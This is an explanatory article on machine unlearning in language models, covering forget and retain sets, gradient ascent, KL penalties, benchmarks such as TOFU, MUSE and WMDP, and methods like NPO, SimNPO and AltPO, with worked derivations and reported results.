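# Combining several objectives in machine unlearning, and how to evaluate the result

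## What unlearning is for and what an unlearning objective is made of

Machine unlearning changes a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data, or of a chosen body of knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Interest grew around 2016, largely because of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Article 17 gives people a broad right to have companies delete their personal data. Deleting a row from a database is easy, but training a neural network spreads the effect of each example over the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its outputs, and nobody knows how to separate out one example's share. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) observes that deleting the whole model would be an extreme response to a single request, because the model also depends on the data of thousands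 of other people.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, and extended it from personal data to copyrighted books and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They kept most of the vocabulary but changed the standard of success.

### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained reference

Unlearning starts with a trained model, the *original model*, and its training data. The *forget set* is the part of the data whose influence has to be removed, and the *retain set* is the rest, or in practice a sample of the rest. An unlearning method takes the original model and these sets and produces the *unlearned model*. This is usually compared with the *retrained reference*, the model that the same training procedure would have produced from the retain set alone. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, who ran a 2023 competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference,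 judge unlearning in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) by how close the unlearned model comes to the retrained one. Two training runs on identical data produce different weights if their random seeds differ, so a strict comparison needs many unlearned models and many retrained ones.

Retraining would meet this standard by definition, but it is slow and expensive. IBM's *Mengajar model bahasa besar untuk “melupakan” konten yang tidak diinginkan*, an undated explainer in Indonesian, estimates that retraining a large language model takes months of work and millions of dollars. Requests also arrive one at a time. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart. GDPR allows 30 days for each request, so the company cannot wait and handle both together. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises a July 2025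 meeting that the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum held for academic researchers and data protection regulators. One expert there doubted that saving requests for the next scheduled retraining would work, since developers with mature model families may keep updating an old base model instead of training a new one.

Some exact methods can take less computation than full retraining. A developer can split the training data among several sub-models and retrain only those whose data a request affects. But if the forget set is scattered across all of them, this takes as much computation as full retraining. Researchers are therefore interested in approximate methods, which adjust the original model's weights but don't guarantee exact unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues gave competitors about a fifth of the time that retraining would take.

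Researchers still need a retrained model as a reference, and they usually get one by working at a small scale. They fine-tune one copy of a pretrained language model on the forget and retain sets together, which produces the original model, and a second copy on the retain set only, which produces the reference. This setup is convenient but a little artificial, because facts learned in a few passes of fine-tuning may not be stored in the weights the way facts from pretraining are.

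### What counts as success depends on the purpose

The first case is deleting a person's data, where the retrained reference is the natural standard because the person wants the model to be as if it had never trained on their data. Lee and colleagues use the example of a patient whose records helped to train a diagnostic model. If an outsider can tell that the records were in the training set, they can link the patient to the disease, even if the model never outputs any of the records. *Membership inference* tests for this by trying to tell from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. It detects both too little forgetting and too much, since abnormally poor performance on a patient's record also reveals that the record was in the training data.

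It is unclear whether the law requires any of this. Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers still debate how Article 17 applies to trained models. In *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue that even a model statistically indistinguishable from the retrained reference may not fulfill the purpose of privacy law, because patterns left in the model can still affect what it outputs about the person.

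For memorised or copyrighted text, the first concern is what the model outputs. United States copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts or ideas in a work, so a model that can summarise a novel but cannot recite it may be acceptable. Gray and Smith report that experts advise matching the test to the aim, checking for verbatim copying if the worry is copyright and for facts in any wording if the worry is privacy. The retrained reference is a weaker guide here than it seems, because a model trained only on copyright-free images can still draw a copyrighted character. Courts also judge "substantial similarity" case by case, and no program can make that judgment for them.

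When the target is hazardous knowledge, unlearning aims to make the model unable to supply it. *Position* (2026), which argues that capability control should be a separate goal from alignment, defines such control as inhibiting or erasing a capacity so that nobody can elicit it. In the first two cases the forget set lists the items to remove, but here it is only a sample from a whole field, and the method has to generalise to material outside the sample. Retraining without the sampled documents would guarantee little because, as Bogen and colleagues stress, removing data cannot target a general pattern such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule, which a model may piece together from many harmless sources.

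The same unlearned model can therefore pass by one standard and fail by another. If it answers every question about a deleted patient with gibberish, the text no longer comes out, but an attacker can infer that there was something to delete. A model that refuses to discuss a publisher's book might satisfy the publisher, but refusing to discuss a virus gives little protection against someone with a *jailbreak*, a prompt built to get around a model's refusals. Bogen and colleagues distinguish between *removal* of data's influence from the weights and *suppression* of content in the outputs, and they classify most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression.

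### The parts of the objective

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. *Cross-entropy loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. The loss has no ceiling: it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. For a question q with an answer a of |a| tokens, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, count only the tokens of the answer:

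loss(q, a) = −(1/|a|) × Σᵢ ln p(aᵢ | q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Ordinary training computes the gradient of this loss, the direction in weight space that raises it fastest, and takes a small step in the opposite direction. *Gradient ascent* instead steps along the gradient to raise the loss on the forget set. It is the simplest forgetting term, and it appears as the forget-set loss with a minus sign in a formula that an optimiser minimises.

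*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x))

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because the order matters. Let P give two outcomes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and let Q give them 0.99 and 0.01. Then

KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

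KL(Q‖P) = 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

The first figure is larger because P often produces the second outcome, to which Q assigns almost no probability. When the order is reversed, that outcome adds little to the divergence because Q almost never produces it. Unlearning recipes use KL divergence to compare the next-token probabilities of the original model with those of the model being changed. Maini and colleagues put the original model first, so their penalty becomes large wherever the new model assigns almost no probability to a token that was likely under the original.

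*Weight noise* is a different kind of ingredient because it changes the weights directly and has no term of its own in the loss. A small random number is added to each weight, typically drawn from a bell curve centred on zero whose width the practitioner chooses. This degrades wanted and unwanted knowledge alike, so a method that uses it also needs a way to restore what should have stayed.

The loss itself usually has some version of this form:

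total loss = a × forgetting term + b × retain-set loss + c × KL penalty

- The forgetting term moves the model away from the forget set.
- The retain-set loss is ordinary training on kept data, which holds up performance there.
- The KL penalty ties the model's output probabilities to the original model's, usually on kept data.

The numbers a, b and c are weights that set the relative importance of the terms, so multiplying all three by the same factor doesn't change the trade-off. The last two terms are both *preserving terms*, but they have different targets. The retain-set loss trains the model to predict the correct text, while the KL penalty keeps its predictions close to the original model's, including the original's mistakes.

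Three of the baselines that Maini and colleagues tested are settings of this formula, each with the negative forget-set loss as its forgetting term. Plain gradient ascent has a = 1 and the other weights at zero, "gradient difference" has a = b = 1, and "KL minimisation" has a = c = 1. To keep compute proportional to the size of the forget set, they drew one retain example at random for each forget example, so when the forget set is small, most of the retain set is never used. Lee and colleagues added the same two preserving terms, one at a time, to gradient ascent and to a gentler forgetting term. Other methods keep the weighted sum but change its terms. RMU, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, adds a forget loss to α times a retain loss, but computes both on the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities.

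### The test beds: TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

TOFU corresponds most closely to the first purpose. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. Because the authors are fictional, a model can learn what it later has to forget only through fine-tuning. In a first draft, most of the authors were born in the 1970s, very often in 1975, and had written books with "whispers" or "echoes" in the title, so the team fixed birthplaces, genres and other attributes in advance to make the authors more varied. The forget set contains 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors (2, 10 or 20). Two further sets of questions, on real authors and on general world facts, check whether unlearning damages knowledge less closely related to the forget set. TOFU specifies the forget and retain sets exactly, which Maini and colleagues acknowledge is seldom possible in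 real cases.

MUSE uses longer, real text. Its News part consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, split at random into articles to forget (0.8 million tokens), articles to keep (1.6 million) and articles held out for comparison. In its Books part, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan wiki about them, so a method has to remove the books while keeping much of what people say about them. (The paper gives the size of the Books forget set as 1.1 million tokens in one place and 3.3 million in another.) MUSE evaluates methods on six criteria. Three reflect what the data's owner may want: no verbatim recall, no ability to answer questions about the content, and no sign that the text was ever in the training set. The other three reflect the interests of whoever runs the model: utility on kept data, tolerance of large forget sets, and tolerance of repeated requests.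 Meeting all six criteria for a set of novels requires much more than copyright alone would.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, serves the third purpose. It has 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, written by experts at a cost of more than $200,000. The first release had 4,157 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, which explains why both totals are cited. Publishing questions about the dangerous knowledge itself would defeat the purpose, so Li and colleagues collected questions about its precursors, neighbours and components. They read a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks what a malicious user would need. A high score is weaker evidence that the model has it, because a model may know the components without being able to combine them.

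Li and colleagues built the forget set from biology papers and GitHub documents, not from the questions themselves, and used general Wikipedia text as the retain set. They unlearned only the biosecurity and cybersecurity portions because they were unsure that the benefit of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the harm to general ability. WMDP has no retrained model to serve as a reference, so the target is the 25 percent that guessing would score.

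### Who uses unlearning in practice

There is very little public evidence of unlearning in production systems. According to Gray and Smith, participants in the July 2025 roundtable agreed that exact and approximate unlearning were both mainly research subjects and that developers were not routinely deploying either. Most developers relied on suppression filters, which check a model's inputs or outputs. The named experts were academics, one of them also at Microsoft, so this is informed opinion, not a survey of companies.

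*An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a 2026 post by the developer Anthropic, similarly states that companies limit access to dangerous knowledge through classifiers and refusal training, neither of which changes what the model has stored. The post presents a method for confining such knowledge to removable modules during training, and adds that none of Anthropic's production models uses it. Anthropic has also experimented with filtering harmful text out of training data, partly because removing harmful knowledge after training had proved difficult.

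Other companies' statements are mostly about intentions. IBM's explainer describes IBM, Google and Microsoft as racing to get unlearning ready for wide use. Koetsier's *Machine unlearning* repeats the vendor Hirundo's own claim that its unlearning can halve hallucinations, which concerns a model's behaviour more than the deletion of anyone's data. Houghton (2026), in *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, reports that developers of music models tell musicians their works can be removed later. In the same article, Chris Castle, who runs the site MusicTechPolicy, warns that a contractual promise to remove works does not prove that an existing model has unlearned them. Courts do not seem to have required unlearning. An undated note from the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, *Machine Unlearning*, found no legal opinion that had used it as a remedy.

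Publicly inspectable work on unlearning comes from competitions, benchmarks and released checkpoints. The NeurIPS competition drew 1,121 teams, who had to make an age predictor forget some of the people whose faces it was trained on, in a realistic but simulated scenario. Microsoft researchers released a version of Meta's Llama 2 7B that they had trained to forget Harry Potter. In November 2026, Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) still reported on unlearning as a controlled study. A company that unlearned something in a live product without announcing it would leave little public trace, so the lack of public examples does not prove that nobody has done it.

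## Why one objective is not enough

Each part of the total loss fails on its own. Gradient ascent ruins the model, the two preserving terms hardly change it, and noise changes it regardless of what is in the forget set.

### Gradient ascent

A language model first computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If z_y is the logit of the correct token and p its probability, then

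p = exp(z_y) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so ln p = z_y − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raising the loss −ln p is the same as lowering ln p, whose derivatives are

∂ ln p / ∂z_y = 1 − p

∂ ln p / ∂zⱼ = −pⱼ for every other token j

Each step of gradient ascent lowers the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability.

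| Probability p of the correct token | Loss, −ln p | Size of the push on its logit, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

Gradient ascent pushes weakest when the model is confident of the answer and strongest when the answer has almost gone. *CE-U* (2025), which proposes a different loss, points out that this is the wrong way round for forgetting. In ordinary training the same gradient has the opposite sign, so the probability p of the correct token approaches 1, the push fades and training settles. Under ascent p approaches 0, and the push grows towards 1 and stays there. Ascent also has no natural stopping point. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that the loss can always rise further, either because the correct token's logit falls or because other logits rise.

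Some accounts put the blame on a gradient that explodes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, differentiate with respect to the probability instead of the logit, which gives a factor of 1/p, or 100 at p = 0.01. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning*, call this gradient explosion. But a small probability barely responds to its logit. The derivative of p with respect to z_y is p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 at p = 0.01, and 100 × 0.0099 is 0.99 again. So the push on the logit stays below 1, and the problem is that it never fades. (The gradient on the weights can still become large, and Pan and colleagues had to cap it in some of their ascent runs.)

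Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proved that gradient ascent moves a simple classifier away from its starting point by a distance proportional to the number of steps, if there are no more forget examples than dimensions and the examples are nearly at right angles to one another. They saw a similar collapse running ascent on TOFU with Llama 2 7B. With 5 percent of the authors to forget, utility quickly fell to zero, and the model's resemblance to the retrained reference improved briefly before falling too. With 1 percent, the resemblance peaked at the sixth step, so anyone using ascent alone has very little time to stop. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) leaves plain ascent out of its comparison of 14 methods because it never converges. In the paper's test run of ascent, the loss on kept data exploded within tens of steps and utility ended at 0.000.

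Ascent makes the model produce nonsense rather than simply forget, partly because it acts on every token of a forget-set answer. In a sentence about a florist, it pushes down "was" and "a" along with "florist". *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.2 1B after ascent on 10 percent of TOFU's authors. When asked what the parents of one invented author did for a living, the original model answered that the father was a mechanic and the mother a florist. The unlearned model repeated "always" to the end of its reply. This repetition is roughly what the derivatives would suggest, since the most probable of the remaining tokens gets the largest upward push. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the same thing happened on questions about kept authors, real authors and world facts. The usual measures of remembering fell to about zero on all of them,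 which would look like success to someone who read only the forget-set scores.

As a model forgets the target data, it also loses other knowledge throughout the process. At each step, Wang and colleagues took the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning objective and the gradient of the model's loss on other data, which estimates how much that step helps or harms the other data. On TOFU with Llama 2 7B, the estimated harm to kept data followed the estimated forgetting in size and timing, and most of it occurred between steps 20 and 40 of about 60. The same happens in image models. In *UNO* (2025), 49 steps of gradient ascent to remove the digit 1 made a generator of handwritten digits forget all the other digits too.

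Ascent can also change the model too little. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, applied it to 1 percent of TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B, and the model still recited forget-set answers word for word. This is probably because a well-memorised answer starts near p = 0.99, where the push is a hundredth of its maximum (see the table), and because 40 question-answer pairs allow few updates per pass. A higher learning rate or more passes would change the model more, but would also bring it closer to collapse.

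*Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) made a reasonable early case for gradient ascent. It argued that ascent needs only examples of what to remove, takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, and should disrupt a large language model less than a small classifier because the larger model has spare capacity. The first two points still hold, but the evidence since then is largely against the third at the model sizes tested. However, Wang and colleagues found that ascent can do more good than harm if it stops early enough. Even the 2023 method combined ascent with training on unrelated answers and a KL penalty.

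### Fine-tuning on the retain set

Fine-tuning on the retain set alone relies on *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of neural networks to lose old abilities while they train on something else.

The organisers of the 2023 NeurIPS competition supplied a baseline that fine-tuned the model for a single pass over the retain set. Triantafillou and colleagues report that the resulting age predictor still classified 93.6 percent of the forget set correctly, against 85.6 percent for retrained models. The target is 85.6 percent rather than zero because a model can guess most people's age group without training on their photographs. The baseline had the lowest forgetting score of the methods they compared. The original model classified 98.98 percent of its whole training set correctly. If it did equally well on the forget set, the baseline closed about 40 percent of the accuracy gap between the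 original and retrained models. Longer fine-tuning might have closed more.

The 1 − p formula explains the weak effect. When the original model already assigns nearly all the probability to the right answers on the retain set, further training on them produces almost no gradient, so the weights barely change. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) makes the general point that a model large enough to fit all its training data perfectly already minimises the retain-set loss, even though its weights also reflect the forget set. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) proves for a simplified model that fine-tuning can achieve perfect performance on the retain set without erasing what the model learned from the forget set. Large language models do not fit their pretraining text this closely, so fine-tuning probably changes their weights more, but nothing directs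 those changes at the forget set.

Pan and colleagues report a comparable figure for harmful answers from Llama 3 8B. Training on harmless retain data reduced the share of harmful answers from 79.18 to 53.92 percent, whereas ascent combined with both preserving terms reduced it to 5.46 percent. It is not entirely clear what the 53.92 percent measures, because they also call that run fine-tuning "from scratch". If they started from the model as it was before training on the harmful examples, the figure is closer to the result of retraining, and would mean that removing the data does not remove the behaviour.

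### The KL penalty and noise

A KL penalty on its own does nothing at all. Let the original model give token j the probability pⱼ, and let the model being changed give it qⱼ. The derivative of KL(P‖Q) with respect to the changing model's logit for token j is

∂ KL(P‖Q) / ∂zⱼ = qⱼ − pⱼ

At the start of unlearning the two models are identical, so qⱼ = pⱼ for every token and the penalty's gradient is zero. This is true whether the original model comes first in the divergence, as in Pan and colleagues, or second, as in Zhang and colleagues, because both divergences start at their minimum of zero. The penalty produces a gradient only after something else has moved the model, and that gradient points back towards the original.

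Changing the sign of the penalty, so that it rewards divergence from the original model, still gives zero gradient at the start. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2023 recipe by Chen and Yang that uses such a reward on the forget set. The recipe works only because it also includes gradient ascent, which moves the model off its starting point.

Noise moves the model immediately but in a random direction. If the noise is small and independent for each weight, with variance σ², the average change in the loss on any dataset is approximately

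(σ²/2) × (sum of the loss's curvatures, one for each weight)

Random noise added to the weights is chosen without using the forget set, and the original model learned the forget and retain sets in the same training run, so there is no general reason to expect the loss to rise more on one set than on the other. Triantafillou and colleagues analysed the seven leading competition entries, two of which added random noise to the weights. Both then trained on the retain set to repair the damage, so their scores provide little evidence about the effect of noise by itself.

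### What each added term is meant to cure

In a combined objective, the forgetting term or the noise changes the model in ways the preserving terms cannot. The retain-set loss is meant to reverse the resulting damage to performance on the retained data. It depends only on the probability of the correct token, so the model can still redistribute probability among the other tokens. The KL penalty compares the model's whole output distribution with the original model's and is meant to limit that drift too.

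Preserving terms help less than one might hope when the forgetting term is plain gradient ascent. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured TOFU's utility score, which combines performance on kept authors, real authors and world facts. The original model scored 0.62.

| Share of authors to forget | Ascent alone | Ascent + retain-set loss | Ascent + KL penalty |
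|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The added terms made little difference for the two smaller forget sets, and for the largest they prevented only a fraction of the damage from ascent. In *LUME*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) found a clearer benefit on a benchmark of short stories and biographies. Ascent alone caused the largest drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and adding a retain-set loss made the drop smaller. Even with this loss, scores on the retain set collapsed in the first passes and partly recovered later.

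This collapse and recovery follows from how the two gradients balance. The retain-set gradient is almost zero while the model still does well on the retain set, whereas the ascent gradient grows as the model forgets. Training can settle only where the two gradients cancel, so if the ascent gradient is not zero, the retain gradient cannot be zero either. The model therefore settles only after losing some performance on the retain set. A forgetting term whose gradient shrinks as the model forgets the answer largely avoids this, which is the main argument for bounded replacements for gradient ascent.

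A preserving term also best protects the material in its own sample. Ji and colleagues show this with a model trained to forget a text about Isaac Newton, using gradient ascent with a KL penalty. After five passes, the model still gave Aristotle's birthplace, which the retain documents covered, but no longer gave the birthplace of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, which they did not cover. After ten passes, its answers about all three people had broken down into repetitions of "Christmas" (the original model had correctly stated that Newton was born on Christmas Day).

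### Knowledge that the two sets share

Better terms and weights can reduce all of these failures. They cannot remove the overlap between what the forget set taught the model and what the retain set teaches it. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, begin with the extreme case, a forget set chosen at random from the training data. For a model retrained without it, those examples are like any other unseen examples, so its accuracy on them should be close to its accuracy on a test set. They bound the chance of a difference of ε or more, for a forget set of |F| examples:

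P(|test accuracy − forget-set accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2|F|ε²)

With 1,000 examples, the chance of a gap of 5 percentage points or more is at most about 1.3 percent. A method that lowers forget-set accuracy far below test accuracy therefore moves the model away from the retrained reference, even if its other terms protect the retain set well.

The argument is weaker for forget sets that differ from the rest of the data, as most real ones do, but correlation can cause problems there too. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues solved a logistic regression exactly and showed that, for some forget sets, the solution of combined ascent and descent lies on the opposite side of the original model from the retrained one. Every step towards that solution moves the model further from the retrained one, so stopping early does not help. They also tested ascent on image classifiers, with and without descent on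 the retain set, comparing 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones at each setting. Most settings either changed the model little or broke it. In one of the better cases, some runs with retain-set training improved forgetting without breaking the model, but they used about a quarter of the computation of full retraining to remove 0.2 percent of the data.

All this assumes that the goal is to match a retrained model. A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge is satisfied if accuracy on that topic falls to the level of guessing. The overlap matters to them because understanding dangerous viruses requires the same biology as understanding vaccines.

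Overlap also allows the removed content to reappear in other answers. Probabilities must sum to one, so lowering the probability of the target answer raises the probability of others, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that some of those will mean the same thing. Li, Wang and colleagues give an example in which a gentler forgetting term was used to make a model forget that an invented author writes in English to reach a global audience. Afterwards, the model answered that she "mainly writes in English".

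Fine-tuning on the retain set does not fully repair the damage unlearning does to material close to the forget set. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses linear models and finds that unlearning harms performance on retain examples more when their internal representations are closer to those of the forget set. The paper also examines training on random labels for the forget set, then fine-tuning on the whole retain set. This second step can restore agreement with the retrained model on every retain example but still leave errors on new questions close to the forget set, because training on the retain set doesn't correct the directions that only the forget examples occupy. The paper suggests improving what the model learns from the forget set in the first place.

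## Choosing the term that forgets

Plain gradient ascent collapses because its push on the correct token never weakens. The alternatives either weaken that push as the model forgets or replace it with a target that training can reach.

### Shrinking the push: NPO and SimNPO

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts a method for training models on human preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. NPO treats every forget-set answer as rejected and leaves out the preferred one. Let r be the likelihood that the current model gives to a whole answer, divided by the likelihood that the original model gave it. Then

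NPO loss = (2/β) × ln(1 + r^β)

gradient of the NPO loss = [2r^β / (1 + r^β)] × gradient of ln(likelihood of the answer)

The last factor is the gradient that plain ascent uses, so NPO is gradient ascent multiplied by a weight. The practitioner chooses the constant β. At β = 0.1 the weight falls slowly:

| r | r^0.1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 | 0.18 |

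The ratio r can fall to 10⁻¹⁰ without an extreme drop in any one token's probability, because r is a product over all the tokens of the answer. A 50-token answer reaches this ratio when each token's probability drops to 63 percent of its original value. A larger β reduces the weight much faster as r falls (at β = 1, the weight is already 0.02 when r = 0.01), and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes plain ascent.

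The NPO loss has a floor of zero, which ascent lacks, but r and the weight only approach zero. Once r^β is small, each step lowers ln r by an amount roughly proportional to r^β, so ln r falls logarithmically with the number of steps instead of linearly. Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for their simple classifier. NPO therefore greatly slows the collapse but doesn't rule it out, and *Unlearners Can Lie* still groups it with gradient ascent as an uncontrolled optimisation.

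Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, trace two weaknesses of NPO to its comparison with the original model. At the first step r = 1 for every example, so every weight is 1 and NPO starts out as plain ascent. On TOFU, most weights were still close to 1 in the first pass over the data, and utility dropped sharply. The ratio also ignores how well the original model knew an answer. NPO can keep pushing on answers that were nearly forgotten to begin with, and neglect the ones that need more work. When the team removed 5 percent of TOFU's authors, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the answers but 0.58 on the shorter half. (TOFU's forget quality is a p-value. It is high when a statistical test cannot tell the unlearned model from the retrained reference, and 0.05 is the usual pass mark.)

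Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the original model from the formula. It replaces r with g, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the current model gives to the answer's |a| tokens:

SimNPO loss = (2/β) × ln(1 + g^β)

gradient of the SimNPO loss = (1/|a|) × [2g^β / (1 + g^β)] × gradient of ln(likelihood of the answer)

Dividing by |a| stops long answers from dominating the update. Among answers of equal length, a well-memorised one now starts with a larger weight than one the model barely knows. With a retain-set loss added to both methods, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99, against 0.79 for NPO. Their utility was almost the same, at 0.58 and 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the original model. The difference was larger on MUSE's Harry Potter task, where the score for knowledge the model should keep fell from 67 to 48 with SimNPO and to 24 with NPO. I would not treat SimNPO as a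 strict improvement, though, because NPO does better on a more demanding test discussed below.

### Giving the model something else to predict

A KL penalty towards the original model cannot start the forgetting because its gradient is zero at the start of training. The gradient on each logit is the model's probability minus the target's, and these begin equal. With a different target, the gradient is large at first, shrinks as the model approaches the target, and reaches zero when the two match. Training then stops by itself because any further change would raise the loss.

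The simplest target is a uniform distribution, which gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/V. A correct token with a probability of 0.99 then gets a downward push of about 0.99, and one at 0.01 gets about 0.01. Under gradient ascent, the two pushes are swapped. Training on random labels, redrawn at every step, gives the same push on average, plus some noise. If the labels stay fixed, the model may memorise the wrong ones. Random labels make more sense for an image classifier, where every label is at least a possible answer, than for a language model, where nearly every random token is nonsense.

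A uniform target also asks for more than forgetting. A retrained model that had never heard of an author would still know that the answer to "Where was she born?" is a place. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, therefore raise the model's uncertainty only up to a limit. They measure uncertainty by the entropy H of the next-token distribution, which is zero when the model is certain and ln V when the distribution is uniform:

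forget loss = average over tokens of max(0, τ × ln V − H)

The constant τ lies between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.5 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gradient for a token becomes exactly zero once the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 179 candidates. NPO's gradient only becomes small, and an unlimited entropy loss keeps disturbing tokens that the model has already forgotten. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) similarly aims to find a loss that achieves forgetting with the smallest necessary change to the weights, and replaces the negated cross-entropy with a local form of entropy maximisation.

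With Llama 3.2 1B, BLADE's composite score on TOFU was at least 0.80 on all three forget sets, compared with 0.69 to 0.80 for PDU, which uses constrained optimisation. With the 3B model, PDU scored slightly higher on the two larger sets. BLADE also repairs performance on the retain set before each forgetting step and adjusts its weighting during training, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the entropy limit.

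A more informative target is an estimate of what the model would have predicted without the forget set. Wang, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Forget Quality and Model Utility*, build one in a roundabout way. They first train a copy of the original model further on the forget set and note which logits rise. They then subtract those rises, multiplied by a constant α, from the original model's logits:

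teacher logit = original logit − α × max(0, further-trained logit − original logit)

Logits that did not rise keep their original values. This "teacher" is a poor unlearned model on its own, partly because it handles paraphrased questions badly. But the team can train the original model to imitate it on the forget set, a procedure called distillation.

The direction of the KL divergence makes a large difference here. Suppose the teacher gives the unwanted token a probability of 0.001 and the model being trained still gives it 0.25. Lumping all other tokens together:

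KL(teacher‖model) = 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.25) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.75) ≈ 0.28

KL(model‖teacher) = 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.001) + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.999) ≈ 1.17

The second form, reverse KL, penalises the leftover probability about four times as heavily as forward KL. In tests of forgetting 10 percent of TOFU's fictitious authors, using the same teacher, forget quality was 0.52 with reverse KL and about 0.00000001 with forward KL. After training, the model assigned the answers it was meant to forget a probability of 0.04 with reverse KL and 0.26 with forward KL.

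One of the invented authors, Hina Ameen, was born in Karachi. After reverse-KL distillation, the model's five most likely completions for her birthplace were Lahore, Islamabad, Multan, Faisalabad and Abbottabad. Models trained to answer "I don't know" refused the direct question but still ranked Karachi first or second when asked to complete a sentence. The distilled model clearly retained that the answer is a Pakistani city, but it may not match a retrained model, which might well answer Karachi, the country's largest city.

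### Plausible alternatives or a refusal

Developers can also write the replacement answers themselves. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, prompt the original model to rewrite each forget-set answer with different facts. Their method, AltPO, then applies the full DPO loss, with the invented answer as preferred and the true one as rejected. If r_f and r_a are the likelihood ratios of the true and the alternative answer, the forgetting part is

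AltPO forget loss = (2/β) × ln(1 + (r_f / r_a)^β)

This is the NPO loss with r_f / r_a in place of r. Each step now raises the probability of the alternative answer as well as lowering that of the true answer, so probability taken from the true answer can move to a sensible one. AltPO and the NPO runs in the comparison both add an ordinary retain-set loss.

The benefit shows up in the model's replies about the forgotten authors, which TOFU's own utility score leaves out. GPT-4o mini judged whether each reply was sensible and consistent with the question:

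| Method, 10% of TOFU's authors | Forget quality | Utility elsewhere | Sensible replies about forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| "I don't know" as preferred answer | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

NPO and AltPO score similarly on TOFU's two main metrics, but four in five of NPO's replies about the forgotten authors were nonsensical or contradicted the question. Mekala and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any positive example for those questions. They think "I don't know" fails as a target answer because it is so far from the model's normal answers that training has to change the weights more.

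An invented answer is still false, and a model trained on a single alternative may repeat it with confidence. AltPO uses several alternatives per question to spread the probability out. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, consider it undesirable to replace knowledge with hallucinations at all, and argue for a fixed refusal. Their method, JensUn, uses the string "No idea", repeated and cut to the length of the original answer. It measures the distance to this target with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

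JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Unlike KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69). JensUn also uses it to keep the model's outputs on the retain set close to the original model's.

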